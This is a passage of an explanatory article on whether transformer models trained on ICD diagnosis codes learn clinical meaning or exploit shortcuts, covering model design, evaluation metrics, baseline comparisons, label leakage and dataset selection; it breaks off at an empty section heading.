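# Do transformer classifiers trained on diagnosis codes learn clinical meaning or shortcuts?

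## How does a transformer read diagnosis codes, and what do its scores measure?

Hospitals and general practices record each patient's diagnoses as a list of short codes. Since about 2019, researchers have fed these lists to transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to predict what happens to the patient next, such as death, a return to hospital, or a disease not yet in the record. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 deep-learning studies of this kind from the years up to May 2023. Transformers were the main model in 22 of them. The most common task was predicting the next visit's diagnoses, followed by predicting heart failure and death.

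Many transformers trained on diagnosis codes score well, but it is hard to say why. A model may have learned some of what the codes mean, for instance that a heart attack weakens the heart muscle and so makes heart failure more likely. It may also rely on a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the available data but stops working when the data are produced differently. One such pattern could be the number of codes that a clinic's staff tend to enter per visit. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how the model turns codes into a risk and what the published scores measure.

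### Where the codes come from

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. Its tenth revision, ICD-10, is organised as a tree. In the NHS's *Chapter IX Diseases of the circulatory system*, the path to a heart attack runs from the chapter (I00–I99) to the block of ischaemic heart diseases (I20–I25) and then to the category I21, acute myocardial infarction. I21 has subcategories, such as I21.0 for an infarction through the front wall of the heart and I21.9 for one with no further detail. I21 applies for 28 days from onset. A second infarction within that time is coded I22, and a healed one is coded I25.2. The same heart attack can therefore appear in a record under two quite different codes, a few months apart.

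The ICD exists for statistics. It began as a list of causes of death and later added illnesses. WHO requires only the three-character category for international comparison and recommends the fourth character for many other purposes, according to its *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems* (2004). WHO's *International statistical classification of diseases and related health problems* (2016) says that the ICD is "neither intended nor suitable for indexing of distinct clinical entities" and that there are constraints on its use for billing. The ICD also has codes for symptoms and social circumstances, which can be used when a patient has no formal diagnosis.

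At the US Veterans Health Administration, medical record technicians assign diagnosis codes, and *TransformEHR* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) lists their uses as clinical studies, performance measurement, workload, costs and billing. Sometimes a code stands for a disease that the patient does not have. German outpatient records add a letter to each code: G for a confirmed diagnosis, V for a tentative one, A for one the doctor has excluded and Z for a past one (*ICD-Code I21*, a page for Germany's Federal Ministry of Health). If a dataset keeps the code but drops the letter, a confirmed heart attack looks the same as one that was ruled out. So a code reflects both the patient's condition and the people who recorded it, and a model receives the two together.

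### From codes to a risk

An invented patient is 58 when his doctor records I10 (high blood pressure) and E11 (type 2 diabetes). At 61 a hospital admits him with I21 (heart attack) and records I10 again. At 62 a follow-up visit adds I25 (chronic ischaemic heart disease). The task is to estimate his risk of dying within a year. The steps below mostly follow *BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2020), one of the first transformers for health records.

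The software first replaces each code with its number in a fixed list, called the vocabulary. The patient's history becomes five tokens, or units of input, in order of time, with a marker at the start and a separator after each visit. The vocabulary's length depends on the level of the tree. ICD-10 has 22 chapters, while Hama and colleagues count more than 15,000 distinct ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, a database of patients from a Boston hospital. Replacing the codes with numbers discards their letters and digits. If I21 is entry 412 and I22 is entry 413, those numbers give the network no more information relating the two codes to each other than relating either one to a broken wrist.

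Each entry then gets an embedding, a vector of learned numbers that stands for the token inside the model. BEHRT's embeddings have 288 numbers each, and Li and colleagues set them at random before training. Whatever closeness I21 and I22 later acquire comes from the records in which they occur. (In the plots that Li and colleagues drew after training, related diseases mostly did lie near one another.)

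BEHRT adds three vectors to each code's vector: one for the patient's age, one for the visit's position in the history, and one that alternates between visits to distinguish adjacent ones. The patient's two I10 tokens start with the same code vector but end up with different vectors because one was recorded at age 58 and the other at age 61. Codes from the same visit receive the same three additions, so their order within the visit makes no difference.

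Next comes self-attention, the operation that mixes information between the tokens of one patient:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The token vectors form the rows of a matrix X. The model multiplies X by three learned matrices to get Q (the queries), K (the keys) and V (the values), each with one row per token. The entry in row i and column j of QKᵀ is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, which is large when the two vectors have large magnitudes and point the same way. The spread of these dot products grows roughly in proportion to √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key vector, so the model divides each dot product by √d to correct for this. Softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled entry and divides the result by the row's total. This produces the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 in each row. Multiplying them by V gives each token a weighted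 average of all the value vectors.

Suppose the model is updating the I25 token and, for simplicity, only three tokens contribute, with scaled scores of 2 for I21, 1 for E11 and 0 for I10. The powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of what the I25 token receives comes from I21, the infarction code. This weighting seems clinically sensible, but nothing in the arithmetic requires it to be, because training moves the three matrices towards whatever values lower the prediction error.

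Each of BEHRT's six layers runs twelve such operations side by side, each with its own matrices, and also contains a small feed-forward network. The model therefore computes 72 tables of attention weights for each patient. It then pools the history into a single vector. An output layer multiplies each number in that vector by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant to get z, and returns 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. If z is −2 for the invented patient, his predicted risk of death is 12%.

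### Pretraining, fine-tuning and two early models

Training sets all of these numbers, usually in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no outcome labels. The software hides some codes, and the model predicts them from the rest of the history. In the *BEHRT* preprint, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) picked 15% of the codes at random; of those, they replaced 80% with a blank, swapped 10% for a random code and left 10% unchanged. The model gives a probability to every code in the vocabulary. If the hidden code is the patient's I21, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to I21. The model can use later codes as well as earlier ones, so the I25 at age 62 is a strong clue.

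Pretraining rewards a model for learning which codes occur together, regardless of why they do. I21 (acute myocardial infarction) and I25 (chronic ischaemic heart disease) occur together because both are forms of the same heart disease. I21 and I10 (hypertension) occur together partly because high blood pressure damages arteries, and partly because the NHS edition of ICD-10 has a note at the head of block I20–I25 suggesting that coders also record any hypertension.

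In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers add an output layer for one task, such as predicting death within a year, and continue training on patients whose outcome they know. This usually adjusts the whole network, including the embeddings.

Li and colleagues trained BEHRT on British general-practice records with linked hospital data. They began with 8 million patients and kept the 1.6 million who had at least five visits and met the quality criteria. General practices and hospitals used different coding systems, so Li and colleagues mapped both onto a small vocabulary of 301 disease groups, known as Caliber codes. BEHRT used a patient's history to predict which of these groups would appear at the next visit, within six months, or within twelve months. Its AUROC was between 0.954 and 0.958. Its average precision was between 0.462 and 0.525, compared with 0.382 to 0.417 for RETAIN, an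 older recurrent network.

The pretraining cohort for *Med-BERT* (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) held 28.5 million patients from more than 600 US hospitals and clinics, about 20 million of whom were used to train the parameters. The vocabulary combined ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, about 82,000 tokens in all. Med-BERT leaves out age but encodes the order of codes within a visit, because billers had ranked them by priority. Rasmy and colleagues pretrained it to predict hidden codes and whether the patient had ever stayed in hospital for more than seven days. They then fine-tuned it to predict heart failure in people with diabetes and the onset of pancreatic cancer, and repeated the cancer task on Truven, a database of insurance claims. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

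| Model | Heart failure | Pancreatic cancer | Pancreatic cancer (Truven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the codes present | 81.0 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Med-BERT without pretraining | 82.8 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Med-BERT with pretraining | 85.2 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| Med-BERT with pretraining, plus a recurrent network | 85.4 | 82.2 | 80.6 |

Pretraining clearly helps. Without it, the transformer does worse on pancreatic cancer than logistic regression, which Rasmy and colleagues attribute to overfitting by a network with about 17 million parameters. But logistic regression comes within about two to four points of the pretrained Med-BERT, even though its only input is a list of the patient's codes, without order or context.

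Many later models predict future events instead of filling gaps. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the GPT design. Its inputs are top-level ICD-10 codes with exact ages, plus sex and a few lifestyle factors. It outputs a rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death, and can use these rates to generate whole future histories. It was trained on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort, where its AUROC averages about 0.76 across diseases. Comet (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025) and RAVEN (*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, 2026) also generate future events.

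### What AUROC and AUPRC count

Accuracy is of little use for rare outcomes. Yang and colleagues predicted intentional self-harm among veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, 1.9% of whom harmed themselves. A model that predicts no self-harm for every veteran would be right 98.1% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer scores that depend on how well the model ranks patients by risk.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity, the share of cases scoring above a threshold, against the share of non-cases scoring above it, for every possible threshold.

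AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of patients above the threshold who are true cases. Li and colleagues report average precision, a common way of computing this area that averages the precision at the rank of each true case.

The chance level of AUPRC is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the outcome. If the scores carry no information, the patients above any threshold are a random sample of all patients, so the expected precision, the share of cases among them, equals the prevalence at every level of recall. Because recall runs from 0 to 1, the area under this flat line is also the prevalence. For self-harm among the veterans, the chance level is about 0.019.

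A small example shows how much AUROC and average precision can differ for the same model. The model ranks ten patients from highest to lowest predicted risk, and the second and fourth die. Of the 16 pairs of one death and one survivor, the model orders 13 correctly, so AUROC is 0.81. Precision is 1/2 at the first death and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.50, against a chance level of 0.20. If each survivor is replaced by ten survivors with the same score, AUROC stays at 0.81. Average precision drops to 0.09, because ten survivors now rank above the first death and twenty above the second, and the chance level falls to 0.024.

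The same effect probably shaped the results of Yang and colleagues. Their model, TransformEHR, reached similar AUROCs for pancreatic cancer (82.0%) and self-harm (79.9%), but its AUPRCs were 78.6% and 16.7%. Such a large gap in AUPRC at nearly equal AUROC suggests that cases made up a far larger share of the cancer cohort. The self-harm AUPRC was still almost nine times the chance level.

Both scores depend only on how patients are ranked. Halving every predicted risk would change neither score, even though a patient with a true risk of 20% would then be told 10%. Calibration, or how well predicted risks match observed rates, has to be checked separately, as Shmatko and colleagues did for Delphi-2M. The scores also don't show how a model arrived at its ranking. A ranking based on heart disease and one based on how often patients visit the clinic get the same AUROC if they put the same people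 in the same order.

It also matters what is being ranked. BEHRT's headline figures do not compare patients with one another. Li and colleagues computed AUROC within each patient, across the 301 diseases, and then averaged over patients, which Rasmy and colleagues criticised as a non-standard definition. For the invented patient, such a score measures whether the diseases he went on to have stand above those he did not. A single list of diseases in order of frequency, the same for everybody, would already do well on it, because most people's next diagnosis is a common one. (Li and colleagues did also plot scores disease by disease, and those do rank patients.)

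In *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank*, Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues (2026) used the same averaging and trained the model once with 43 disease groups and once with 9,217 ICD-10 codes. For the next visit, AUROC rose from 0.841 to 0.953 with the longer list, while average precision fell from 0.375 to 0.045. They attribute these opposite changes to sparse labels. Nearly all of the 9,217 codes are absent from any one visit, and most are rare enough to be easy to rank near the bottom, but finding the few codes that do appear is much harder.

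Repeated diagnoses also raise the scores. Chronic diseases are recorded at visit after visit, so a model gets credit for predicting diabetes in someone whose record already includes it. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* identifies this as a key pitfall in evaluating such models. When Li and colleagues counted only diseases that were new to the patient, BEHRT's AUROC for the next visit fell from 0.954 to 0.904, and its average precision fell by more than half, from 0.462 to 0.216.

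## What would count as learning the clinical meaning of a code?

Even BEHRT's score on diseases new to the patient doesn't show whether the model learned anything about the diseases themselves. The phrase "learning what a code means" is also too vague to test. A model might be able to do four things with a code such as I21 (acute myocardial infarction), listed roughly in order of difficulty.

1. Telling codes apart. The model treats I21 differently from E11 (type 2 diabetes). This takes almost nothing. Two random vectors practically never coincide, so BEHRT could do it before training began.
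2. Knowing which codes occur together. After reading I21, the model gives a higher probability to I25 (chronic ischaemic heart disease). Pretraining on hidden codes rewards exactly this.
3. Knowing medical relations. The model's internal vectors or predictions reflect that I21 and I25.2 can be the same heart attack at two dates, that I21.0 is a kind of I21, that high blood pressure helps to cause heart attacks and that heart failure is a complication of them.
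4. Responding to the patient's condition. If the condition changes while the clinic goes on recording in the same way, the predicted risk moves by about the right amount. If only the clinic's habits change, the risk stays where it was.

The gap between levels 2 and 3 is wider than it looks. When US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, the code for a heart attack changed from 410 to I21. Med-BERT's vocabulary contains both codes, which mean the same thing but rarely appear in the same visit. The codes that appear with them differ too, because high blood pressure is 401 in ICD-9 and I10 in ICD-10. A model has to learn the match indirectly, mainly from patients whose records span the switch. Co-occurrence also doesn't show which condition is the cause and which is the complication. Dates help, but not reliably, because many people first learn they have diabetes during a hospital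 stay for a heart attack, and the cause is then recorded with or after its effect.

Level 4 is a claim about what would happen if a patient's condition were different. No dataset contains the same patient with and without a heart attack, so researchers have to approximate the comparison. A change in the patient's body also reaches the model only through the codes, so the model can't be expected to respond to an illness that nobody has recorded.

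A model can reach either level 3 or level 4 without reaching the other. A logistic regression with a sound weight on I21 might respond correctly to heart attacks even though nothing in it relates I21 to I22. Conversely, a transformer's embeddings might group the heart diseases together while its output layer depends mostly on the number of visits.

### The relabelling argument

A cardiologist knows from medical training what "I21" means, but a transformer provably gets no information from the characters themselves if each code is a single token and the embeddings start out random.

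Let E be the table of embeddings, with E[c] the row for code c. For a history c₁, …, cₙ, the model's prediction is

g(E[c₁], …, E[cₙ])

where g stands for everything after the lookup: the additions for age and visit, the attention layers and the output layer. The model uses a code's number only to find its row, and g never receives the number.

Now shuffle the labels. Let π be any rule that gives each code a new label from the same vocabulary, with no two codes sharing one, and rewrite every record accordingly. Move the rows of the table in the same way, so that the new table E′ has E′[π(c)] = E[c]. The rewritten history then fetches exactly the vectors that the original history did:

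g(E′[π(c₁)], …, E′[π(cₙ)]) = g(E[c₁], …, E[cₙ])

Suppose π swaps I21, a heart attack, with S62, a fracture at the wrist or hand. The invented patient's history is now I10, E11, S62, I10, I25. S62 now has the row that I21 had, so his predicted risk of death is still 12%.

A model that predicts codes has a second table on its output side. If its rows are rearranged in the same way, the only change is that the probability that used to go to I21 goes to S62. Sahasrabudhe (2025) states this as a lemma in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) prove it for complete GPT-style models in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, as part of a longer list of weight changes that leave a model's function intact.

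The same argument extends from a finished network to training. Suppose run A uses the original records and a random starting table, while run B uses the rewritten records and the same table with its rows moved to match. At the first step, both runs make the same predictions for the same patients, so they make the same errors. Run A's correction to the row for I21 is therefore the same as run B's correction to the row for S62. The two tables still match after the update, so the reasoning applies to every later step. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) contains similar algebra for a simplified transformer without feed-forward layers, on artificial sequences whose labels are interchangeable.

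The software draws every row of the random starting table independently from the same distribution, so run B's starting table was exactly as likely as run A's. Training on the rewritten records therefore produces the same models with the same probabilities as training on the originals, apart from the relabelling. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) calls a training procedure with this property equivariant. If WHO had assigned I21 to wrist fractures and S62 to heart attacks, and coders had followed, the models would have been just as good.

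A model may still learn some medicine, but only from patterns in the records: which codes appear together, in what order, at what ages and before which outcomes. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, draw the same conclusion about models that give each clinical event its own token. A code with few training records therefore has few chances to move away from its random initial vector, and a code with none keeps that vector. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding*, point out that when a model moves to a hospital with a different coding system, all the new codes need random vectors.

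### When a name does carry information

The argument fails if the software splits codes into shared parts. If I21 becomes the characters I, 2 and 1, the row for "I" is used for every circulatory disease, and reordering the rows can no longer make up for an arbitrary shuffle of whole codes. What the model learns about I20 (angina) then affects how it treats I21. Shared parts can also create misleading links. A final 9 means "unspecified" in many categories, so it links I21.9 to the unspecified forms of unrelated diseases.

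The argument fails more thoroughly when a model uses the codes' descriptions. Hur and colleagues replaced the lookup table with a text encoder, a network that reads each code's description and turns it into a vector. "Acute myocardial infarction" and "subsequent myocardial infarction" share two words, so even an untrained encoder has some basis for relating them. A pretrained encoder also brings what it learned from other text. Gupta and colleagues tested a milder variant, in which each code remains one token but its embedding starts from a language model's vector for the description. In these models, a shuffle separates codes from their own descriptions, so experiments that hash or scramble the names are informative.

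Researchers can also supply the ICD tree, for instance by adding vectors for each code's block and chapter to the code's own vector. Swapping I21 and S62 then makes a difference, but swapping I21 and I22 still does not, because both belong to block I20–I25 and the tree doesn't encode how codes within a block differ.

Medical knowledge may also have entered before training, when people chose the vocabulary that the relabelling argument takes as fixed. BEHRT's 301 disease groups rest on people's decisions about which codes stand for the same disease, so the model deserves no credit for discovering those equivalences. Grouping codes this way can help a model a lot. Gupta and colleagues note that SNOMED CT, a more detailed coding system, has 768 entries for diabetes other than type 1.

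### Can patterns of use amount to meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. Form is the symbols themselves, and meaning is the link between symbols and something outside language. They imagine an octopus that eavesdrops on two people and learns to imitate their messages from statistics alone. It could use the word "coconut" fluently and still be unable to pick one out. If they are right, a classifier that learns only from patterns in diagnosis codes cannot learn clinical meaning either. It can predict what tends to follow I21, the code for a heart attack, but it could not recognize a patient having one.

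On the distributional view, learning how a code is used may be enough to learn its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a version in which a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Physical features could not define it, since a stamp could be made of glass or exist only online. They conclude that researchers cannot determine what a symbol means in a model from its training data and objective, and have to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) adds that text is more than form because people who understand the language wrote it, and that most of these people use "bacteria"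 competently with only a vague idea of what counts as one.

Critics can accept all this and still ask for grounding, a connection between the model's states and the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes five kinds of grounding and treats reference to things in the world as the central one. It argues that some language models achieve this through their causal history, without cameras or bodies. A code model also has a causal history, which runs from the blocked artery through the blood test, the doctor and the coder to the token, but whether it is the right sort of history is an open question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

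Level 2 falls short even on the distributional view, because diagnosis codes come from recording habits as well as disease. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning meaning from text to learning about gravity from the motion of the moon, which works because gravity produced the motion. A model that recovers whatever produced the diagnosis records recovers a mixture. For instance, a count of how often I10 and I21 appear together does not separate the effect of damage to arteries from that of the NHS coding note. People who locate meaning in relations should want the relations that medicine recognises, which is level 3. That will probably not satisfy those who insist on grounding. Level 4 comes closest to what they ask for, because it ties the prediction to changes in the patient. Both levels can be used without first settling the philosophical dispute.

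### What makes a pattern a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Standard tests use new cases from the same source as the training data. Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut passes these tests. The rule people wanted, which the paper calls the intended solution, also passes the more demanding ones.

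Their toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. It learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the layout changed. Because all three rules work on the original layout, testing on that layout alone could not have shown which one the network was using.

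A pattern can be real and still meet the definition. Cows do tend to stand on grass, but a network that relies on the grass to recognise them fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so this helped the detector, but the hospital's identity gave little information about the lungs in the picture. The detector did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

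The same can happen with codes. Suppose a clinic's doctors write out a full list of diagnoses only for patients they are worried about. Long lists then predict death because those patients are sicker, and a model that counts codes would rank patients well by risk. If the insurer then starts paying for each recorded diagnosis, everybody's list grows and the predicted risks rise, although nobody's health has changed. The model fails at level 4 because it relies on a pattern that held throughout its training data but no longer does.

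Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the model is for. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the clinic only wants to forecast next month's workload, and its habits stay the same, counting codes is a good method. It becomes a shortcut when someone interprets the output as a statement about a patient's health or uses the model somewhere with different habits.

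A drop in performance after a change does not by itself prove that a model used a shortcut. If a new treatment halves deaths after heart attacks, a model that had correctly learned the earlier risk of death associated with I21 will overestimate the current risk, even though the way the code is recorded has not changed. Level 4 therefore specifies what changes and what stays fixed.

Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result equally well. A shortcut would explain a high AUROC on new patients from the same hospital as well as knowledge of the codes' clinical meaning would.

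## How can a classifier score well without clinical meaning?

A model can get a high AUROC by checking for a single code. Suppose a hospital has the records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom died within a year. One code appears in the records of 40 of the patients who died and 95 of the 950 who survived. A model that checks only for this code has a sensitivity of 40/50, or 0.80. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, is 855/950, or 0.90. For a yes/no model like this one, the AUROC is the average of the two, 0.85.

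The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. In 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of such pairs, only the patient who died has the code, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 26%, either both patients have the code or neither does, so they tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, which is also the average of 0.80 and 0.90. The model flags 135 patients, of whom 40 died, so its precision is 40/135, or about 30%, compared with 5% by chance.

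Adding a second code with the same frequencies raises the AUROC to 0.94 if the model just counts how many of the two codes a patient has. This assumes that the codes occur independently of each other among the patients who died and among the survivors. Real codes overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller. The AUROC would be the same whether the first code stood for heart failure or was one that a single ward's staff add out of habit when they are worried about a patient.

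### How close simple baselines come

A bag-of-codes baseline uses only which codes a patient has, or how often each appears. Logistic regression, one such baseline, came within a few points of the pretrained Med-BERT, and other comparisons have found similar or smaller gaps. The gaps should be large if most of the transformers' score came from relations between codes.

In *Comparing natural language processing representations of coded disease sequences for prediction* (2024), Beaney, Jha and colleagues used the general-practice records of 6.3 million people in England with at least two long-term conditions. They trained Med-BERT, BEHRT and a new model, EHR-BERT, to predict hidden codes in records from before 2015. EHR-BERT also takes gender, ethnicity, deprivation and calendar year as inputs. They then froze the models, turned each patient's history into one vector, and used logistic regression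 on these vectors to predict events in 2015. The baseline replaced the vector with 212 binary indicators, one for each disease category. Every regression also included the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and level of deprivation.

The 212 indicators predicted deaths among people aged 60 and over, emergency department visits and emergency admissions about as well as Med-BERT did. BEHRT did better and EHR-BERT did best, but Beaney and colleagues call the absolute improvement small. All three transformers beat the indicators at predicting visits for hypertension, diabetes or depression. The design probably understates what transformers can do, because nobody fine-tuned them for the outcomes. For new cases of the three diseases, AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 in the original BEHRT study, and Beaney and colleagues suggest the lack of fine-tuning as one reason for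 the difference.

John, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, gave every model the same unordered input: age, sex, a comorbidity score, and yes-or-no indicators for the past year's diagnoses and prescriptions. They compared a transformer and another deep network with logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The four methods did not differ significantly in predicting dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder for held-out patients from the same database. On other databases the two simpler methods did better, except when the training database was one of the two largest (the largest had 7.8 million people in its dementia cohort). As John and colleagues point out, the transformer had no pretraining and no dates, so the comparison is weak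 evidence about BEHRT or Med-BERT. But it suggests that attention finds few useful combinations of codes that decision trees or logistic regression would miss.

The comparison least favourable to transformers is *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025), which used EHRSHOT, a public benchmark built from one institution's records. They sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 groups, such as "ischaemic heart diseases", and counted how often each group appeared in the past year and before that, which gave 776 numbers per patient. They compared these counts with CLMBR, a transformer that reads the codes in order. Its developers had pretrained it to predict the next code on 2.57 million patients from the same source, according to *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026). Gao and colleagues gave the same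 two classifiers either the counts or CLMBR's vectors and reported the better result for each input. The table gives their scores, in per cent, for predictions at each patient's earliest eligible visit.

| Outcome | Prevalence | AUROC, counts | AUROC, CLMBR | AUPRC, counts | AUPRC, CLMBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of 7 days or more | 24.9 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 62.9 | 58.1 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 4.5 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 |
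| Readmission within 30 days | 8.2 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 4.6 | 91.7 | 85.9 | 38.4 | 18.3 |
| Hypertension | 14.3 | 72.9 | 70.3 | 33.5 | 32.5 |
| Heart attack | 7.1 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 22.3 | 18.1 |
| High blood lipids | 12.7 | 73.2 | 70.7 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Lupus | 2.6 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 11.8 | 9.8 |

The counts score higher than CLMBR on every measure except AUROC for lupus. When Gao and colleagues used each patient's latest visit instead, CLMBR scored higher on long stays, with an AUPRC of 59.0% against 54.9%. The counts do include some medical knowledge, because the codes are grouped using the ICD tree and its counterpart for drugs, and this grouping improved the results in every task.

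Other results on the same benchmark are more favorable to the transformer. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces scores from the public EHRSHOT leaderboard, where CLMBR averages an AUROC of 82.4% for intensive care, long stays and readmission, against 77.4% for boosted decision trees trained on counts. But for new diagnoses, CLMBR averages 70.7%, behind both the boosted trees (71.9%) and logistic regression (74.9%). The leaderboard results differ from those of Gao and colleagues on which method better predicts long stays and readmission, probably because the counts were prepared differently and different visits were included. If such choices can reverse the ranking, a transformer's lead over one baseline is weak evidence that it has learned clinical meaning.

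*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) tested two pretrained transformers, CEHR-GPT and MOTOR, on predicting cancer risk. A pretrained model's predictions three years before diagnosis were better than XGBoost's one year before, which is a large advantage. That XGBoost model used only diagnosis codes, so richer input may explain part of the gap.

If a transformer only matches the score of a bag-of-codes baseline, that score is no reason to credit it with any clinical understanding that the baseline lacks. The two models may still work differently, and the baseline itself captures some clinical meaning if it gives a sensible weight to I21 (acute myocardial infarction).

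### Codes that give the answer away

Some of the highest scores come from codes that were assigned after the point when the model is supposed to make its prediction. Hospital coders typically assign ICD codes after the patient has gone home, and *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) explains that the codes don't record when the diagnosis was made. If a researcher attaches these codes to the admission date, the model receives information from the end of the stay, a problem called label leakage.

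Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well a model can predict deaths in hospital from leakage alone. They used 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, 2.0% of which ended in death. Their logistic regression, given only each admission's own ICD codes, had an AUROC of 0.976, higher than that of published models that used many more kinds of data. Its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest (odds ratio 220), brain death (113) and palliative care (98).

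Leakage, where the input codes reveal the outcome, can produce a near-perfect AUROC whether or not the model has learned any medicine. For example, a model that predicts death from the code for brain death may have learned what that code means. But its score doesn't show that it can predict death in advance, because the code is recorded only after the patient is brain-dead.

The problem is common even though the documentation of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV warns against it. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 of the most cited prediction studies that used these databases. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's ICD codes as input. US hospitals mark which conditions were present on admission, but coders add these marks after assigning the codes, so filtering by them does not solve the problem. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, although hospitals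 sometimes revise them in disputes with insurers.

Researchers also find leaks in their own work. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care after 48 hours. The previous version's input included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until discharge. The new version removes it and also leaves out diagnosis codes, because MIMIC-IV gives them no timestamp. Timestamped data can still reveal the outcome if the observation period runs too long. An order for comfort care close to the end of a stay can amount to a record of the death, so *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) compares scores from the first 24 or 48 hours with scores from the full record.

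A code can also reveal the outcome when its date is valid. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Attention Network for Medical Condition Identification*, predicted which members of a US health insurer would have stage 3 chronic kidney disease in 2020 from their 2017 to 2019 records. Their network uses attention but is not a transformer, and its AUROC was about 0.90. Its most influential code, by a factor of four, was stage 3 chronic kidney disease. As with BEHRT's repeated diagnoses, much of the model's measured performance came from people who already had the disease, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge. When Beaney and colleagues excluded people with an earlier diagnosis, every method did worse.

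### Who gets into the dataset

The same kidney study shows how the choice of patients changes a score. About 9% of the 800,607 eligible members had the disease in 2020. Fang and colleagues kept all of these cases and a random sample of the other members, so that cases made up a quarter of the data. Sampling like this leaves AUROC unchanged on average but inflates precision.

In the example with 1,000 patients, if the dataset keeps all 50 who died but only a random 150 of the survivors, about 15 of the remaining survivors will have the code. Precision rises from 30% to 40/55, or 73%, although the rule is the same. When the model is used on ordinary patients, most of its alarms will be false, and its predicted risks will be too high unless someone corrects them for the sampling.

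Recruitment can also create patterns in the data. UK Biobank, whose data trained Delphi-2M, enrolled living volunteers, mostly aged between 40 and 70. Its records therefore contain no deaths before enrolment, and the death rate jumps from zero at enrolment. Shmatko and colleagues warn that an analysis can wrongly attribute this jump to unrelated facts recorded at the same time. They also note that cancers and other deadly diseases are affected, because people who died of them early could not volunteer.

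### Suspicion, visits and data sources

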